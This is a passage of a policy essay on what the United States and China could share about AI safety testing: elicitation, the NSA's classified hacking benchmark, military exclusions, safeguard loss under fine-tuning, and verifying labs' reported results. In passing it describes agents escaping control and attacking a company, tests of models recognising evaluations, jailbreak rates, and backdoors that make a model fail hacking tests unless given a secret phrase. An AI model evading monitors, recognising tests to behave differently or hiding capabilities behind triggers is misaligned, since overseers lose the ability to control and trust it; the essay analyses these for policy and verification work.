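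The other easier area is protocols, the written procedures for developing and testing AI. They mostly record what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model to write one. The main difficulty is political, because governments and companies tend to push for standards that suit them.

Infrastructure is harder to share because a large computing cluster for safety experiments can run other experiments too, and each partner would have to worry about what the other installed on it. Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for software that only runs tests. Such software contains no dangerous questions until somebody loads them. One example is the UK institute's program Inspect, which the international network of institutes has already used in a joint exercise.

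The last area is the evaluations themselves. Measuring a model seldom improves it, but testers use techniques known as elicitation to get its best performance, and these can work just as well for an attacker. One well-known example is telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks. A test also gives developers a good score to aim for. How much this matters depends on the subject, since a test for false or biased answers gives away far less than a test of hacking.

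Bessent's phrase, "best practices for evaluating and testing", covers parts of both protocols and evaluations. Delegates who compare rules about when to test and who must approve a release are discussing protocols. If they go on to explain how they get the best performance from a model, they have moved, perhaps without noticing, into evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider the harder area.

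The advice to concentrate on less sensitive subjects is also of limited use to Washington and Beijing, which want to talk mainly about hacking, biological weapons and AI agents that escape control. An exchange about biased answers would put few secrets at risk, but it would do nothing about those dangers. It might also be difficult, because the two governments would define a biased answer so differently.

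### Permissive action links and safer armies

Even sharing a test that reveals no secrets can help a rival's army by making its AI dependable enough to use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares this to giving someone "seatbelts and brakes" and finding that they drive faster. For example, a Chinese headquarters might have an AI agent that plans supply routes but occasionally includes a bridge that doesn't exist. Officers who know about the fault will check every route or avoid using the agent. If American testers explain how they catch invented facts, the developer can remove most of these errors, and the headquarters may start to rely on the agent.

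RAND draws the comparison with permissive action links, the nuclear locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan. American officials feared that Pakistan, once surer of its control over its weapons, would keep them at higher readiness, and that this would add more danger than the locks removed. So the same safety device could be worth giving to one country and not to another, depending on what each would do with the extra confidence. (Fear was not the only reason. RAND adds that American experts had little history of contact with their counterparts in Pakistan or China, which also got in the way of sharing.)

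China could resemble either case. The People's Liberation Army has already asked for AI in planning, drone control and hacking, so unreliable models have not stopped it from experimenting. But most of those requests were small, and an army can experiment with a system for years before letting it affect anything important. Unreliability may well be partly holding back the larger uses, and RAND's objection is strong for those. The worst outcome would be a partly fixed system that officers trusted enough to deploy but that still made mistakes serious enough to start a crisis.

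On the other hand, an agent that evades control can also harm people outside the army that runs it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a company outside the exercise, and a Chinese military agent could do the same to an American company. The US government has to weigh the danger of a Chinese army that uses AI more confidently against the danger of one whose AI escapes control more often. Nobody has a good estimate of either danger, and which is greater probably depends on whether the AI is a planning assistant or an agent that can move freely through a network.

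RAND proposes favouring non-technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. The United States might even learn more than it shares, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that some of these subjects could also encourage a rival to develop AI faster, and that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques eventually. But it argues that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress speeds up.

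The second concession has become more important since January 2025, at least for testing. Shanghai AI Lab already has its own tests for extreme risks, so keeping the general design of such tests from China would now delay very little. Withholding elicitation techniques could matter more, because a laboratory may have found one that nobody else has, and anyone who learned it could use it immediately.

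### What "25 percent safer" would mean

Sheehan's rule of thumb favours sharing a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. This is reasonable because many safety techniques make a model at least a little more useful, but someone has to work out the two figures to apply the rule.

Moonshot has come about as close to doing so as anyone could expect. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, its staff had found that hacking material had got into both the text the model learned from and the practice tasks on which it improved by trial and error. Moonshot removed this material and kept the general programming. It then tested the model and a similar, untreated version on finding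 and exploiting software flaws. The treated version scored 81 percent and the untreated one 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

It is hard to turn this into a percentage of safety. The treated model fails on 19 percent of the test, up from 9.5, so a company could correctly say either that it fails twice as often or that it succeeds about a tenth less often, whichever sounded better. An attacker might not notice the difference, because if the failures were a matter of luck, someone who gave the treated model two tries at each task would succeed about 96 percent of the time.

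The same number also measures offensive power. To a safety officer at Moonshot, the drop to 81 percent shows that the treatment worked. An officer looking for a hacking model would see that Kimi K3.1 Pro exploits four flaws in five and might gain almost ten points if someone restored the missing material. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so a military unit with suitable data could try. The unit could also learn which training material the skill came from by reading Moonshot's explanation of how to make the model safer.

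Moonshot ran its comparison on its own model, using its own test. To apply Sheehan's rule, American officials would need to know what a technique would do to Chinese models. They could partly find out by downloading Kimi or Qwen and trying the technique on it. Chinese officials would have to guess about Claude or GPT, because the weights of those models are not public. Neither side has a test for how much a technique would help an army, which depends on the army's data, staff and plans.

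The rule is therefore most useful in clear cases, where rough figures are enough. For example, a list of signs that an agent suspects it is in a test is clearly safe to share, but software that doubles the number of flaws a model can exploit is not, even if testers wrote it.

Sharing a score can also encourage restraint. Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It can follow that policy only if it knows roughly where the frontier is, but it cannot inspect the strongest hacking models, which are American. The July assessment gave it some idea. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The results also gave Moonshot's competitors a target, but they would have wanted to catch up anyway.

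### The National Security Agency's benchmark

American testers may not be free to decide what to share, because much of their country's testing now belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, intercepts communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA this role. He had postponed signing an earlier version in May because he worried that it might hinder the American lead over China. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that the draft would have given the government access to the most powerful models for 90 days before launch, and that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were already fighting over who should test them.

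The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Developers can then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licence. NIST, which houses the civilian testing office, has only a consulting role in this part of the order.

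The Congressional Research Service describes the assessments as covering both defensive and offensive uses of AI in cyber operations. A high score is therefore a warning to the agencies that protect hospitals and banks, but the part of the NSA that breaks into foreign networks might welcome it.

The NSA's role seems to be larger than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the system to "a secret regulatory regime". Meanwhile, the civilian office's role shrank. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the office in June to stop publishing its assessments while they put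 the order into effect. It did publish the Kimi K3 assessment with its British partner the following month, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model.

Some Americans object to the arrangement for domestic reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances act as independent assessors. That could well improve the benchmark, but it would not make it easier to discuss with China.

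For the US-China dialogue, the classified threshold is the biggest obstacle. If the Chinese delegation asked what score makes Washington worry about a model, the Americans could not give the NSA's answer. They could describe the order, which is public, or the policies that American companies publish. It would be better to build a second, unclassified benchmark for use abroad, starting from public tests such as ExploitBench. It would be less demanding than the secret one, and Chinese testers would know that, but both sides could at least discuss the same tasks.

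China is also treating these abilities as strategic goods. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describes a proposed ban on exporting AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, slipping past defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Safety testers look for almost exactly these abilities. Companies would need a licence to export AI that finds and exploits software flaws. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to start registering exports at once, even though the list was still a draft.

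These rules would give test scores legal consequences. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), ranking in the world's top ten for performance, usage or safety would be one sign that a model needs a licence. A Chinese company might then have a reason not to disclose an excellent result. Discussing what to test for would hardly count as an export, but handing over a test kit that included an AI tool for finding flaws might.

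### The cryptography request

In an ordinary hacking test, the testers plant the weakness and know how to exploit it. They have no known solution when they test whether a model can break the encryption that banks and websites rely on. If the model succeeds, it has discovered a real weakness, and anyone with the test result can use it to attack those systems.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which governments chose to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

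After the companies reported their findings to the government, the NSA asked them to pause this kind of research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies continue only through tightly defined teams working closely with the agency. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption itself. He found it unclear whether all the laboratories had paused.

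In their reply, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that they need to know what a model can do before they release it, that early discovery gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

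The companies and the NSA disagreed about whether to continue the research, but both wanted to keep the details secret. Even what they made public gave a rival some help. A Chinese cryptographer now knows that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the mathematics rather than in careless programming, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them, which narrows the search considerably. But the government could hardly have disclosed less, because it needed everyone else to replace the old encryption. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA's advisory called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told agencies to isolate systems that they could not fix at once.

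An exchange with China could not safely go further than that public warning. Each side could tell the other that it tests new models for code-breaking, and perhaps how it keeps those tests secure. Each should keep the test problems and results to itself.

### Four tests at three levels of detail

The table below applies Sheehan's fallback, a more general discussion, to four things testers might bring to a meeting: the topic (what they test for), the method (how they set up and score the test), the items (the actual tasks and answers), and the scores (the results for particular models).

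| What testers bring | Topic | Method | Items and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack benchmark | Share the stages of an attack that the test covers. This gives away little, since public tests cover the same stages. | Share the scoring rules and time limits. Keep back elicitation techniques and attack software, which would strengthen a rival's model at once. | Share public items only. Private ones give away attack routes and a training ground, and new scores show one's own strength. |
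| Biology troubleshooting test | Share the general kinds of laboratory problem. Naming particular pathogens would show which ones worry a government most. | Share how to compare novices with and without a model's help, using a harmless procedure. This gives away little. | Share harmless examples only. The real answer key is expert advice on rescuing a failed experiment, and scores show which models give it. |
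| Test for evading human control | Share the behaviours of concern, such as switching off a monitor. This gives away almost nothing. | Share most of it. The cost is that a rival's agents, including military ones, may become more dependable. | Share retired scenarios and general findings. Current scenarios lose their value once models train on them, and full records show what monitors miss. |
| Protocol for reporting results | Share who reports, to whom and when. This gives away some of how the government works. | Share the whole form. This gives away very little. | Share a form filled in for an invented model. A real one gives away whatever the test behind it does. |

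The biology test becomes dangerous soonest because its answers are practical knowledge that takes long experience to acquire. Someone may understand a procedure from a textbook and still fail for months because of a small mistake that an experienced technician would spot. A good troubleshooting test contains those mistakes and their remedies. China's draft controls would also ban exports of certain technology for genetically modifying pathogens, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). So neither government is likely to want detailed biology questions crossing the border, which should make it easier to agree on harmless substitutes.

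The test for evading control offers the most safety while revealing the least military detail. Its method has already spread without an agreement. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, adapted a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation that seems to threaten its goals or continued operation. The researchers then looked for signs that the model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, reports scores of 60 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not better behaviour.

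Chinese developers could learn something from those results that matters to everyone who uses their models, and it is hard to see what the People's Liberation Army would gain from the percentages. RAND's objection still applies to this row more than to the others, because a developer that learns to catch evasive agents will also have better agents to offer an army. That drawback seems worth accepting for methods that detect sabotage or escape, since those failures could reach American networks. The case for sharing is weaker when a method mainly makes an agent better at finishing its work.

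The test items need protection for a different reason. If they end up in a model's training data, the model may recognise them later, and a good result will be meaningless. Even partners who trusted each other completely would have to keep their current scenarios private, so either government can refuse a request for test items without accusing the other of anything.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows why the reporting protocol is useful. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the practice network, with a fixed limit on the text it could process, and it completed the attack once. Two American models had completed the attack six and seven times out of ten. Someone who saw only "completed the attack" would think all three were equally dangerous. A common form would have spaces for the model's version, the state of its safeguards, its tools, the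 number of attempts and the limit on each.

China's draft export rules are also more favourable to this kind of work. According to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), a Hong Kong report, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for technology exports that form part of international standard-setting. It is uncertain whether a bilateral protocol would count as an international standard.

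The first technical session could begin with the reporting form and then cover methods for catching evasive agents. The hacking part could use only ExploitBench and other public tests, which both countries can run on their own models, and the biology part could cover only harmless procedures. American officials would need the NSA to agree to a list of what their testers may discuss, preferably before the testers travel.

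## Writing the military exclusion

Governments that agree on civilian AI rules usually add a sentence excluding their armed forces. The United States and China would also need one if their exchange of testing methods ever became a duty to test. Small differences in its wording could determine whether a commercial laboratory has to test the models it builds for a defence ministry.

### Exclusions that governments have already accepted

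The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a company, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act's preamble, in the version from the Council of the EU, covers mixed cases. A supplier that sells one system to both armies and hospitals must make it comply, although the army's own use stays outside the Act. An army's use of a civilian system is also outside the Act. A relief agency that borrows a military system, even temporarily, must make sure that it complies.

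Small changes in wording can change what a military exclusion covers. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short guide to the Act, describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military, defence or security purposes. If an army used an ordinary chatbot to plan a raid, the Act would exempt that use, but the guide's wording would not, because the chatbot wasn't designed for war. In Europe the Act prevails over the guide, but American and Chinese negotiators, working in two languages, could easily each come away with a different version.

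The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and "matters relating to national defence" fall outside it altogether. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that dual-use systems remain covered when their intended use is unrelated to national security, and that security agencies must still obey international human rights law. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary published by Opinio Juris, nevertheless calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". The drafters avoided having to define defence by taking the phrase about national defence from the organisation's own statute, but the United States and China have no such phrase to use.

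Both countries belong to the United Nations, whose members created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain". The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

The exclusion broadened during the negotiations. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement. In the next draft, the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. By 17 July, a further draft had extended the exclusion to everything the panel and the dialogue do.

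The UN General Assembly handles military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which in turn leaves out civilian AI. A model could therefore come under one resolution as a public product and under the other once an army adopts it.

Such exclusions are common, although nobody seems to have counted them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that defence exemptions recur across its sample, which includes Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. Its figures leave out defence rules because governments often do not publish them, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one.

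### Why the precedents are weaker for two rivals

These texts show that governments can sign civilian AI rules while military AI stays unsettled. But most of those governments had little reason to fear what the others would do with the exemption. None of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied hosts a frontier developer. And Germany did not have to worry that France would use the AI Act's military exemption to overtake it.

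The European exclusion settled a dispute over how much power EU institutions, including the courts, have in national security, rather than one over military rivalry among member states. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) traces the exclusion to a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, which held that governments could claim a security exemption only for purely governmental activities. In response, member states sought wording that would also cover private companies, and they got it in the AI Act.

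The military exclusion was also easy to grant because the rules required fairly little of anyone. The UN panel only writes reports. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and they found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

The United States and China would each exempt the systems the other worries about. A patient in Lyon benefits from a well-tested medical system even if every army in Europe ignores the AI Act. But a hospital in Ohio gains much less from Chinese tests of a public model if the People's Liberation Army has an untested version that can break into the hospital's network. The precedents are therefore good support for exchanging methods but much weaker support for a mutual duty to test, because the value of that duty depends on what the other side does.

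### Four places to draw the line

Negotiators could follow the EU and exempt AI based on its purpose. This would protect systems an army orders for itself, including their specifications, while keeping public products covered. But a laboratory could train its next model under a defence contract, call it a military system, and leave it untested until it decided to sell a public version. Outsiders would see the contract only if the ministry published it, and an unusually long wait for the company's next release could equally mean that training had gone badly.

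Vogiatzoglou points to a commercial constraint on use of the exemption. A company that supplies both exempt and covered customers may have to build two versions of its system, and a separate version purely for national security might not be profitable. This constraint is strongest when the customer is a European security agency with an ordinary budget, since a superpower that wanted an untested model badly enough could pay for one.

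An exemption based on who develops the AI would leave out what military and other state laboratories build and cover everything that companies build. At present this would cover the models that matter most, since companies make the most capable ones in both countries. It would also be easier to apply than a test of purpose, because the leading companies are few and well known. But it resembles the European court's position, which member states took deliberate steps to overturn, and defence ministries that buy from companies would probably object again.

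If the line between civilian and military models depended on who developed them, a state could get around it by having a company hand a half-finished model and a few engineers to a military laboratory, which would complete the training. The transfer would leave some traces, such as researchers who changed employers and stopped publishing, or a new computing centre on a military site. Each of these has innocent explanations, but several together would be suspicious.

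Defence ministries would probably prefer an exemption for anything the armed forces use. It would cover even an unmodified public model on an officer's laptop, and nobody would have to explain how the officer used it. A laboratory could most easily abuse this exemption by giving a new model to the military a year before launch, then arguing that the model had no civilian users and that there was nothing to test yet. Outsiders could hardly detect this, especially if the army ran the model on a sealed network.

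It is also hard to say who counts as a military user. The National Security Agency is part of the US Defense Department and examines unreleased commercial models. Under a carelessly written exemption, that examination might count as military use and take the model out of the agreement. Police forces cause a similar problem because national security agencies increasingly work alongside them, as Vogiatzoglou notes.

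The strictest approach is to cover every model above a certain level of capability or training computation, whoever builds or uses it. The AI Act already has a similar rule for civilian models, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations carries systemic risk. South Korea also uses a capability threshold. Most of the other jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that define general-purpose AI use a written description, which leaves more room for dispute.

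A threshold exempts military systems only if they are small. The vision software in a drone would fall below it, but a frontier model that plans operations would not. A laboratory could evade the threshold by testing a model just below it and then improving the model with further training or better tools, though outsiders might notice a series of models just below the threshold. A state could also train a large model without declaring it, and no wording can solve that detection problem.

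*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that oversight of weapons should depend on how a system behaves, because labels such as "fully autonomous" describe real systems badly. A drone that crashes into its target may need a human to approve the target on one mission and choose it without approval on the next. The paper proposes extra oversight for any military system that depends on modern AI and has some part in decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This is the opposite of a military exclusion, and two rivals are unlikely to accept it soon. But the point about labels also counts against exemptions based on a system's purpose or user, since a government can change either by issuing a memo.

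### One laboratory, two versions

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in March and tests it twice. The model solves 12 of 20 hacking tasks with its safeguards off, and gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests with them on. The laboratory releases the model to the public in April. In June it trains a copy further on military reports and removes some of the refusals that officers found obstructive. The defence ministry installs this copy on a classified network in July and connects it to its own data and tools.

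| Step | Exempt by purpose | Exempt by developer | Exempt by user | No exemption above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: training and testing | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| April: public release | Covered | Covered | Covered, except for soldiers' use | Covered |
| June: further training for the ministry | Exempt | Covered, unless the ministry does the training | Unclear until delivery | Covered, if the copy counts as a frontier model |
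| July: use on the classified network | Exempt | Unclear, since a company built it and the ministry runs it | Exempt | Covered, unless the duty falls only on developers |

All four wordings cover the events of March and April, so the laboratory could truthfully report that it had tested its model, and a foreign government could reasonably be reassured. The wordings differ on whether they cover the copy. If the ministry had instead commissioned the model in January and received it before the public did, a purpose or user wording could also exempt the March test.

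The score for harmful answers stops applying to the ministry's copy in June, before any officer has used it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a safety evaluation applies to only one version of a model, and that a few hundred training examples, costing a few hundred dollars, can remove its safeguards. That would be a deliberate attack, but ordinary retraining can have a similar effect. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares a small Llama model with versions that developers had adapted for medicine. The original gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of high-risk medical questions. One medical version did so for 61.2 percent, and another for only 4.8 percent.

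Both of those versions were medical, so a copy's purpose does not show how much its behaviour has changed. Other experiments also found that further training weakened safety on average, though the effects were smaller. Across ten adapted models in *NeST* (2026), further training raised the average success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model past its safeguards, from 44.5 to 53.8 percent. In *SafeGene* (2026), training for a new task often weakened safety across five families of models.

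The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the benchmark or the automatic grader could change the conclusion. Some retrained models answered in gibberish, which the graders could not judge reliably. A foreign government therefore could not take the March score and add a standard correction for military training.

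In the military case, some of the change is intentional. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing the refusals that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission while keeping other safety behaviour. A ministry that followed this advice would want its copy to answer some requests that the public model refuses. The public model's refusal score would therefore be wrong for the copy, even if the retraining had no side effects.

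The hacking score should remain informative for longer. The testers measured it with the safeguards off, so removing refusals does not by itself change it. But training on records of real attacks could raise it, and so could the ministry's tools in July. A rival could therefore treat 12 out of 20 as a rough lower bound on what the copy can do, but would not know the upper limit.

A threshold wording therefore needs a rule for when a modified copy must be retested. Retesting after every change would be impractical because developers adjust their models constantly. A workable rule might require retesting after any further training that removes safeguards or adds material on hacking or biology. A defence ministry would see at once that complying would reveal to others how it had trained its model.

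### How much to leave out

The practical case for a broad exclusion is that defence ministries would otherwise block the text. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as the kind of concession usually needed to satisfy many nations. The UN drafts also moved steadily towards a wider exclusion. The Pentagon, which would not accept Anthropic's limits on Claude, would probably object to a narrower one.

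A broad exclusion also protects secrets better than a narrow one. If only certain military systems were exempt, each government would have to explain which of its systems qualified, and the explanations would be useful intelligence. The EU also justifies its exclusion in the AI Act's preamble by arguing that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

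Armies have strong reasons to want equipment that works, so military AI may still be tested even if a civilian agreement leaves it out. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that defence systems already have to meet standards for procurement, certification and operation in practice.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, doubt that those standards are holding for AI. Engineers traditionally judged defence systems against an agreed level of acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced this with looser ideas of safety, citing a race with China as justification. They also argue that armed forces are adopting general-purpose models without the assurance they would demand of other equipment. An enemy could exploit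 the resulting flaws. If they are right, a broad exclusion leaves out the least examined systems in the setting where mistakes do the most harm.

The paper is an argument about standards and does not measure how often military AI fails. Armies may also test classified systems more thoroughly than outsiders can see. But a rival cannot see those tests either, so they would do little to reassure it.

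Military systems can also move into civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that regulators who first see a system at that point can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the system. The same problem would arise under a US-China agreement if a laboratory built a model for an army and later sold it abroad with no record of early tests.

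The threat of a veto is serious enough that any agreement between the two countries will have to exempt military use, but it can still cover commercial models that have not yet reached the military. Bessent's phrase "before their release", taken literally, would not cover delivery to an army. A better text would require developers to test each frontier model before supplying it to anyone outside the company, including the armed forces. It would exempt whatever a ministry then did with its copy, and it would require each test result to identify the version tested.

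This wording would close the first-customer gap with little inconvenience to defence ministries, which might wait a few weeks longer for a model. They would not have to reveal that they had ordered it, because a duty to test need not include a duty to publish. The US and Chinese governments would both know that the wording did not cover models trained from scratch by a military laboratory.

One sentence like the UN's would be enough for the exchange of methods now under discussion. It should exclude only military uses of AI, not every subject of military interest. Every army is interested in hacking tests, so a broader exclusion would let either delegation refuse to discuss them.

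## Checking that reported test results are genuine

If the United States and China committed to testing frontier models, each would want evidence that the other had run the tests. How much evidence each needed would depend on what the other had promised.

### What each promise needs

An exchange of methods needs no verification, since each side can try the methods on its own models. When a laboratory promises to run a test, a checker has to rule out that it skipped the test, cut it short or ran it on a model other than the one it named. The checker doesn't need the score for this, so the score can stay secret.

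To verify a promise not to release dangerous models, a checker has to know that the reported score is true, that it falls on the safe side of the agreed limit, and that the released model is the one the laboratory tested. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a government must rule out undeclared models, which is a separate problem from checking declared ones. They estimate that a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater will look for that part.

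Most of the difficult checking would concern American models, because American testers can download open-weight Chinese models but Chinese testers can't download Claude. If a model's weights are dangerous, though, testing it after release is a poor substitute for checking it beforehand.

### Confirming which model the laboratory tested

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the authenticity of evaluations as one of three goals for verification, along with locating AI chips and making sure that known chips are not running a large training job. To confirm that a reported score is genuine, a checker first has to know which model produced it.

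The standard tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the string. A laboratory could therefore give a foreign government the hash of the model it tested. If the model it later deploys has the same hash, the two are identical.

A laboratory that calculates the hash on its own computers can report any string it likes, so the calculation has to happen on hardware that the checker trusts. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this problem nearly solved in theory but expected a version fit for international use to take one to four years.

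The other difficulty is that developers often change a model between testing and release for ordinary reasons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's latest models, reports that the independent tester METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Those two versions would have different hashes even though nobody had cheated.

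Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-proof record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly recommends signed records of each version, its training data and its test results. Ordinary software projects already keep records like these. A system for AI records that could withstand a hostile government is not ready, because the checker would also have to trust the hardware and software that produced the records.

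In a cruder method that needs no special hardware, the checker asks the tested model and the public one the same questions and compares the patterns in their answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include statistical signatures of this kind in a type of audit that they expected to be ready by mid-2026. The comparison could reveal a crude substitution but might miss a small change that affects only rare requests.

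### Re-running a sample

Once the checker knows which model it has, it can repeat part of the test. Suppose a laboratory has promised not to release a model that solves 250 or more of 1,000 hacking tasks, and its new model solves 290. The laboratory relabels 50 successes as failures and reports 240, so 5 percent of the reported results are false.

Suppose 5 percent of the reported answers are false. The checker picks 60 tasks at random and watches the laboratory repeat them. The chance that all 60 reported answers are true is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the checker has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false answer. The length of the test hardly affects this figure, so 60 re-runs would work nearly as well for 100,000 tasks.

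The checker can improve the odds by considering which way the laboratory would lie. A laboratory that wants its model to look harmless will report successes as failures, so all 50 false answers will be among the 760 reported failures. If the checker picks 60 of those failures at random, the sample will include at least one false answer about 98 percent of the time.

Small lies are harder to catch. If the model had solved 255 tasks, the laboratory could get below the limit by changing 10 answers, or 1 percent of the total. Sixty random re-runs would then find a false answer only about 45 percent of the time, and the checker would need about 300 re-runs to get back to 95 percent. However, a lie this small could only hide a model that was barely over the limit.

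Randomness is a more serious problem, because the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose 2 percent of honest results come out differently the second time. An honest laboratory would then have at least one mismatch in 60 re-runs about 70 percent of the time, so a single mismatch does not show that a laboratory cheated. If the checker objects only after four mismatches, it will wrongly accuse an honest laboratory about 3 percent of the time, but it will catch the laboratory with 50 false answers only about 60 percent of the time. If it does 200 re-runs and objects at nine mismatches, it will catch that laboratory about 94 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one about 2 percent of the time.

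Baker and colleagues also outline ways to control the randomness so that a repeated run gives the same output. This should be easier for a list of short questions than for an agent that spends hours on a network. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts to attack the British practice network, so repeating a single attempt would have provided little evidence about whether the report was honest. For tests like that, the checker has to compare success rates over many attempts.

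Re-running even a very large sample of tasks does not help if the laboratory substitutes a different model. If it presents an older model that solves only 200 of the 1,000 tasks, every re-run will match the report, and the checker will have confirmed an accurate score for the wrong model.

Test results can be misleading even when they come from the right model. A laboratory could train the model to fail hacking tasks unless the request contains a secret phrase. The hash would still match, and re-running the tests would give the same results. *AI Integrity* warns that tests that only query a model from outside are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor like this.

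Auditors could re-run a sample of the tests today if a laboratory gave them access. Brundage and colleagues group this with checks for statistical signatures, as the same type of audit. They expect it to expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but not sophisticated fraud.

### Questions from the other side

A laboratory that knows the test in advance can train the model to do badly on those tasks. Letting the other government write some of the tasks makes this harder. The two sides could agree on the subject and difficulty, then exchange hashes of the model and the hidden questions. After that, neither side could change its model or questions without the other noticing.

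A simple version of this already exists. In the lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, evaluators send a model their own private questions over an online connection. But the company has agreed to help, and the evaluators depend heavily on what it tells them.

Rivals would have more to argue about. If the Chinese side wrote a task about finding flaws in a particular American router, the Americans would suspect that it wanted to know the flaws. The laboratory would also see each question as its model worked on it, so the side that wrote it could use it only once. That side would be reluctant to use its best questions, and the laboratory could blame a bad score on unfair ones.

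### Secure hardware and neutral sites

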